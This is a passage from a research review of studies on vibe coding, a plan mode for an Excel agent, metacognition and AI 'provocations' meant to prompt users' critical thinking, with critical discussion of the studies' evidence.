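In February 2025 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described a style of programming he called "vibe coding". He told the AI what he wanted, accepted all its changes without reading them, and pasted any error messages back in. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) examined how people who said they were programming this way actually worked.

Sarkar and Drosos found 35 videos on YouTube and Twitch and chose five for close analysis, about eight and a half hours in all. They chose long, lightly edited videos of realistic projects in which the programmer thought aloud. Two of the five showed the same developer's project, so there were four programmers. One was making an animated diagram, and another was building a website to help international students apply for jobs.

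The programmers worked in cycles. They set a small goal, prompted the AI, skimmed the new code, ran the program and then either refined the prompt or fixed the problem themselves. As they skimmed, they looked at the size of the changes and at a few familiar names. One accepted many changes within two seconds. Only one kept fairly close to Karpathy's description and refused to fix an error by hand. Another reviewed code so often that a viewer objected that "code review is not vibe coding".

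Early choices could be hard to undo. In a video outside the final five, a programmer building an exchange-rate app asked for historical rates, wanting a range of dates, but got a box for choosing a single date and accepted it. When the programmer later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the app, the result was a single date again, and the programmer blamed the earlier code. Sarkar and Drosos call this "context momentum". It is a small example of the problem in *Intention Is All You Need*, because the software's guess gradually replaced what the programmer had wanted.

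They see vibe coding as an early case of "material disengagement", in which people direct an AI to work on the material of their craft, here code, instead of doing so directly. They expect the same to happen with reports, spreadsheets and presentations. The programmers they watched were mostly doing what Sarkar had called critical integration, and used their expertise to choose models, spot bad code and decide when to take over.

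Sarkar and Drosos concluded that vibe coding redistributes the need for expertise rather than removing it, but their videos can't establish this because everyone in them could already program. They had planned to compare programmers with non-programmers and dropped the question for that reason. The study shows how experts used their knowledge, but not what happens to people who have none. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025) describes Sarkar and Drosos's study as the most comprehensive of developers vibe coding, but also notes that its findings come from experts. Selecting videos with realistic projects and running commentary may have favoured careful programmers, and all of them were performing for an audience. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), based on interviews and comments on Reddit and LinkedIn, includes people who asked the AI about code that a programmer would ordinarily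 have read, and one who sometimes had no wish to learn to program.

### Planning with a spreadsheet agent

Professional coding agents often have a "plan mode", in which the agent sets out what it will do and the programmer can change the plan before work begins. It was unclear whether this would suit spreadsheet users, who tend to discover what they want as they go along. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, including Sarkar, built a plan mode for Excel and tested it in February 2026 (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026).

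A user might ask for a household budget. The agent asks about income and the period to cover, and the user can skip any question. It then presents a plan of up to seven steps, each one sentence long. The user can delete a step about debt payments, ask for a chart, and run only the first four steps to see how the budget looks. The agent cannot change the workbook until the user tells it to start.

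The 24 participants each did one task with Plan Mode and a similar one with "Act Mode", in which the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) began work immediately. Half created a budget and a schedule. The other half used large data tables to choose a holiday and a film.

| Average per task | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 min | 8.8 min |
| Messages from the user | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Messages refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
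| Different requirements stated | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| New requirements stated only after seeing the agent's edits | 10% | 35% |
| Text generated by the model (approximate tokens, or word fragments) | 11,000 | 17,000 |

Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. They stated about the same number of requirements in both modes, but with Plan Mode they stated more of them before the agent edited the spreadsheet. The finished workbooks had similar contents, and participants were about equally satisfied with them (22 of 24 with Plan Mode and 23 with Act Mode). But they preferred Plan Mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration, especially for the budget and schedule.

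Many participants liked having controls they did not use. Fourteen praised the ability to edit or rearrange the plan, but only two edited it directly, and only ten changed the first plan in any way. Kumar and colleagues regard the sense of control as a benefit in itself, but it could also be a risk if people feel in control of a plan they have barely examined. Nine participants who gave many requirements at the start enjoyed Act Mode more, and one said that anyone who had to plan that much "might as well just do that myself".

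Several factors weaken the preference for Plan Mode as evidence. Participants had a longer introduction to Plan Mode, including a demonstration of its controls. They expressed the preference when choosing directly between the two modes, but when they rated each spreadsheet separately, the ratings were nearly identical. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which has since released a plan mode in Excel's Copilot based on this work.

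Kumar and colleagues suspected that the agent's questions drew out only what users would have said anyway, or what the agent would have done without being told. They also suggested that both modes might have made people less creative. They could not test for mechanised convergence, because nobody did the tasks without AI. But the study does show that the difficulty for users has changed since *What It Wants Me To Say*, when users of Codex had to learn how to phrase a request. Users of Plan Mode could answer questions, but then had to judge whether the plan was any good.

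Professional programmers report a similar change. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), respondents said that with AI they searched documentation less, were deeply focused less often and had less control over the design of their code. They also more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. But they reported little or no difference in how much original code they wrote and practically none in how much time they spent debugging, which suggests that disengagement from code is far from complete. The survey measured programmers' impressions, not how well the agents work.

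Sarkar returned to the subject in *Autonotism* (2026), subtitled "the choices we could have made in AI-assisted programming". Programmers had been suggesting other choices since Copilot's early days. A Hacker News user quoted in the 2022 paper asked, "Why is the computer trying to code and leaving mistake catching to me?" and wanted to write the code and have the AI look for mistakes.

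## Critical thinking and AI that challenges its user, 2024–2026

Leaving people to catch an AI's mistakes assumes they can tell when their own judgement is good enough. This is part of metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* that using generative AI requires a good deal of metacognition. Sarkar and his six co-authors presented the paper in May 2024 at CHI, a leading conference in human-computer interaction.

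They compared someone using generative AI to a manager delegating work to a team. A manager has to know the goal, break it into tasks others can carry out, judge the results and change the plan if they are poor. The manager also has to decide whether to delegate at all. Someone who asks an AI to draft an email faces the same decisions on a smaller scale, such as what the email should achieve and whether it would be quicker to write it unaided.

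Much of this depends on confidence. Suppose a person checks ten AI answers, feels 70 per cent sure of each verdict and gets seven right. Their confidence is correct on average, which psychologists call good calibration, but they feel as sure of the wrong verdicts as of the right ones. Feeling less sure of the wrong ones is called resolution. People also tend to think less about information that is easy to process, and language models write fluently even when they are wrong.

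Tankelevitch and colleagues suggested that software could help users plan and evaluate their own work, or demand less of them by explaining its output and letting them adjust it. They based the argument on psychology and earlier studies of AI users, and did not test either approach.

### From assistant to provocateur

Sarkar soon proposed a more combative kind of help. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024), the cover story of the October issue of *Communications of the ACM*, begins with a real exchange from a study of data analysis. A professor of American history asked the Bing chatbot, "How should we evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson?" It replied that by general consensus Jefferson was "a complex and contradictory figure", who championed democracy and tolerance but owned hundreds of slaves and fathered several children with one of them.

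A reader could check the facts about Jefferson's slaves and children, but no reference book can settle whether this is a fair summary of him, or whose consensus it is. Historians learn to ask who produced an account and why, which sources it uses, and how other accounts differ. The professor had this training, but a curious member of the public might not.

Sarkar uses the term "provocateur" for an AI that challenges its user, rather than an assistant that only gives an answer. A provocateur might add questions to help the reader evaluate the answer, or compare the authority of its sources. It might replace the prose with an argument map, a diagram of the evidence for and against a claim. It might also point out how the reader's own position could affect their view of nationalism and slavery. Given a draft report, it would look for weak arguments and hidden assumptions, and ask whether the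 report was worth writing.

Sarkar's evidence that this could work comes mainly from education. In the 1980s Gavriel Salomon found that students made lasting gains in reading comprehension when software periodically showed them questions, such as what image they had formed from the text. Sarkar acknowledges that these results may not carry over to people at work, who have different needs and constraints. Another difficulty is that a model that leaves a point of view out of its answer may also leave it out of its criticism, so the user has to judge both.

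He also concedes that a "constant barrage of criticism would frustrate users". He proposes moving away from chat towards something more like a notation, since maps, lists and algebra help people think without interrupting them. His clearest example is the argument map, but the first system he and his colleagues built used short written comments instead.

### If the AI made no mistakes

Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced that system in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, a paper for a conference on spreadsheet errors. They argued that hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, are not the greatest risk of using AI in spreadsheets, and called them "gaps we know how to plug". Their reasons were that models were improving on tests of accuracy and could look up facts or hand arithmetic to a calculator, while other tools could help users find the remaining errors.

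This was a forecast based on tests published by 2024. A falling error rate still leaves some errors for users to find, and missing one can have serious consequences. Sarkar and colleagues themselves mention the lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

The paper's main argument does not depend on the forecast, because it concerns work that has no single right answer. A summary with no false statements can still stress the wrong points or suit the wrong audience. People tend to accept the first solution that seems good enough, and Sarkar and colleagues feared that AI would supply such solutions so readily that people would stop considering better ones. More accurate AI could make this worse by giving people less reason to look closely.

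### What knowledge workers reported

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied when people think critically about AI output at work. They used Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to survey 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week. More than 70 per cent were under 35, and nearly all used ChatGPT. Each described three occasions on which they had used AI for work, and the researchers kept 936 examples after removing vague or duplicate ones.

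For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically. They rated how AI had changed the effort of six kinds of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the result.

Participants reported critical thinking in 555 examples, or 59 per cent. They usually meant by this making sure the work was good enough. A nurse checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines, and a lawyer checked whether the laws ChatGPT had cited existed. People who had not thought critically often said the task was trivial or that they trusted the AI with it. Others lacked time. One sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job.

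Confidence in the AI had the strongest association with these answers. Each extra point was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a log-odds coefficient of −0.69). For someone with a 60 per cent chance of reporting critical thinking, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 43 per cent. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task oneself was associated with odds about 30 per cent higher, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the result with odds about 36 per cent higher.

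Most participants also said that AI reduced the effort of thinking, though less so for evaluation:

| Activity | Examples needing less or much less effort | Difference in effort per point of confidence in AI | Difference per point of confidence in oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling knowledge | 72% | −0.11 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Comprehension | 79% | −0.13 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Applying knowledge | 69% | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.08 |
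| Analysis | 72% | −0.15 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Combining ideas | 76% | −0.12 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Evaluation | 55% | −0.23 | 0.10 |

The differences are modest for a scale that runs from −2 to +2. It is also unclear what "less effort" means. A person might do the same thinking more easily, leave it to the AI or skip it, and Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused an easier task with easier critical thinking. In their written answers, participants described their effort shifting from finding information to verifying it, and from producing work to steering the AI.

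None of this shows that AI makes people worse at thinking. Confidence in the AI may lead people to check less, but people who check and find mistakes may also lose confidence. An easy task could explain both the trust and the lack of effort, since people have good reason to trust ChatGPT with a spelling check and little reason to think hard about it. The researchers asked each person once, about occasions they remembered, and did not measure anyone's skill. To show a lasting loss, they would have had to test how well people think without AI, before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with similar people who had used it less or not at all.

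Lee and colleagues state that their analysis "does not establish causation", though they also conclude that AI "can inhibit critical engagement with work". Some press coverage went further. Berger's *Fortune* article, *AI might already be warping our brains* (2025), correctly reported that the survey had found an association, but its headline presented "atrophied and unprepared" judgement as a warning from the new study. The phrase comes from the paper's introduction, which paraphrases Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that if machines do the routine work and people handle only the exceptions, people lose the practice they need for those exceptions. Her argument may well apply to generative AI, but the survey did not test it.

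### A shortlist with objections

The system from *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* helps people choose a few items from a long list, such as charities to receive a grant. Like BrainCel a decade earlier, it was meant to help users judge the software's output. The user loads a table and types an aim, such as "Prioritise children". A language model then suggests up to five factors to consider, each with a criterion that the user can edit.

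A "provocation" appears beside each factor the model suggests. It is a comment of at most two sentences on what may be wrong with the factor. If the factor is whether an application contains words related to children, the provocation might be that this misses applications that mention only schools. If the factor is the size of the grant, the provocation might be that a larger grant doesn't necessarily do more good. The user can change the factor, make it less important or ignore the comment.

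When the user applies a factor, the model classifies each row as meeting it or not. A row earns 1 point for meeting a factor of high importance, 0.66 for medium and 0.33 for low, and the software ranks the rows by their totals. A charity that meets one high-importance factor and one low-importance factor scores 1.33, so it ranks just above a charity that meets two medium ones and scores 1.32. The researchers called such choices essentially arbitrary, since they were studying the comments and not the best way to rank charities.

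In *It makes you think* (2025), Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues tested the system with 24 people, nearly all experienced spreadsheet users. Only 12 of them saw provocations. In each group of 12, six people shortlisted charities and six chose films for a "family movie night of bad movies". Everyone doing the same task started with the same factors.

If AI leads people towards similar choices, provocations might make their lists more varied. The researchers compared every pair of lists within each group of six, scoring their similarity from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). They also gave participants questionnaires about reflection and trust.

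| Median | With provocations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of lists, charities | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of lists, films | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Reflective thinking (standard questionnaire) | 3.31 | 3.59 |
| Reflection when working with AI | 3.68 | 3.79 |
| Trust in the system | 5.29 | 5.04 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The lists were more varied with provocations in both tasks, as the researchers had hoped, but the evidence is weaker still because the 15 scores come from pairing six lists. Each list affects five scores, so the scores are not independent. Variety is also an imperfect sign of thought, since, as Lee and colleagues point out, someone may think hard about an AI's suggestion and then keep it.

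The study was too small to settle the matter. Drosos and colleagues calculated that it had a 47 per cent chance of detecting even a large effect, and that the usual 80 per cent would have required about 26 people in each group. Answers to four individual questionnaire items did differ significantly. People who saw provocations agreed less that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong, and less with two statements about needing to understand the data or the subject. They agreed more that the system "provides security". With dozens of items, some differences will appear by chance, but all four suggest that people felt safer relying on an AI that criticised its own suggestions. The researchers raised the possibility that people had relied too much on the provocations.

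Drosos and colleagues' positive findings come from what participants said while working and in interviews. One realised that box-office takings measure a film's popularity more than its quality. Another had assumed that bigger grants have proportionally bigger effects, and said a provocation helped to counter this bias. A third wanted to add a new factor to narrow the list. The researchers found examples of every level of thinking they had looked for, and reported only kinds that had not occurred in the other group.

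These remarks show that a short comment can make someone reconsider a choice, but not how often this happens or whether the final choices are better. The researchers classified the remarks themselves and acknowledged an interest in provocations succeeding, although they discarded many of their early interpretations for this reason. The study's results do not fully support the claim in the paper's subtitle that provocations "help restore critical thinking".

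### Annoyance, expertise and trust

Sarkar's worry about constant criticism was justified even with one comment per factor. Some participants compared provocations to cookie notices and licence agreements. One was "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it", and others said they would pay less attention when they were in a hurry. Drosos and colleagues suggested making provocations look less like warnings and more like part of the tool. But someone with a deadline may ignore a well-designed comment too. The survey had already found that lack of time was one reason people did not think critically.

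Users' knowledge of the subject also matters. The psychologist Daniel Willingham argues that critical thinking depends on knowledge and practice in a particular field, so people cannot learn it once as a general skill and apply it anywhere. Sarkar and colleagues discuss this objection in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, noting that Willingham also accepts that general habits, such as looking at both sides of an issue, make critical thinking more likely. A provocation can encourage such habits and sometimes supply a missing fact. One participant who knew little about charities had not considered that a new charity would have no track record. A participant with more expertise said that the provocations only reflected what they already knew.

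One response is to base the criticism on knowledge of the field. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that do this. ArtBot, which 13 people tried, draws on art history. It might ask whether learning that an artist made a painting during a revolution changes the viewer's interpretation. Privy, which 12 people tried with its AI features, takes software developers through known types of privacy risk and asks them to judge how serious each one is. Both require users to write down their own thoughts before the AI offers more help, which makes its questions harder to skip than a yellow box.

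Some participants found the questions engaging, while others were frustrated because they wanted answers. Experts occasionally found the questions condescending or redundant, and novices sometimes treated the software as an authority and may have given its suggestions too much weight. Von Davier and colleagues speculate that general questions such as "Why?" would have worked less well than specialised ones, but they did not compare the two. Their observations suggest that specialised provocations still need to suit the user's level of knowledge.

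People may also say they want to be challenged and then distrust the challenge. *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?* (Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews that Sarkar and others held with 18 employees of a global technology company in the summer of 2024. Each participant discussed a problem from work with AI agents playing a designer, an engineer and a machine learning researcher. Another agent, called Sage, could sum up the discussion.

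Participants valued colleagues who challenged them and wanted the software to do the same, but they trusted its suggestions most when these matched solutions they were already considering. They wanted sources or an explanation for unfamiliar suggestions. One data scientist said she could draw on what she knew of her colleagues' work and intentions, but could not tell what an AI wanted or valued. Several participants feared that using such a tool would mean talking to colleagues less, and some preferred to use it to prepare for those conversations.

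The agents had instructions to build on one another's ideas, in the manner of "yes, and", so this was not a test of an AI designed to disagree. But participants found unfamiliar suggestions hardest to trust, which is a problem for anyone building a provocateur, because unfamiliar criticism is the most likely to change a person's mind. Giving evidence with each objection might help, though it would also give a busy user more to read.

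### Taking the argument to the public

On 26 September 2025, Sarkar gave a talk at TEDAI Vienna titled "How to stop AI from killing your critical thinking". Microsoft Research previewed it in a blog post about a worker who hands one task after another to AI, including making slides, and fears becoming a "professional validator of robots' opinions". The phrase is a joke, but it also describes what critical integration could become if people judged AI output all day and contributed little of their own. The talk's title presupposes that AI harms critical thinking, which the survey did not establish. According to the more cautious blog post, some studies find that AI can improve critical thinking, while others find the opposite.

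In early 2026 Sarkar gave a talk called "The Science of Thinking with Artificial Intelligence" to a business conference and then to policymakers at the Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy. In March he joined a Council on Strategic Risks panel on what happens to human thinking "when AI does the thinking for us". He opened VibeCon in April with a keynote whose subtitle described the future of programming as "the courage to surprise", and in May he spoke on the main stage of AI Week Milan. Sarkar also lists an invited keynote on 12 December 2026 at a workshop on AI and the self at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.
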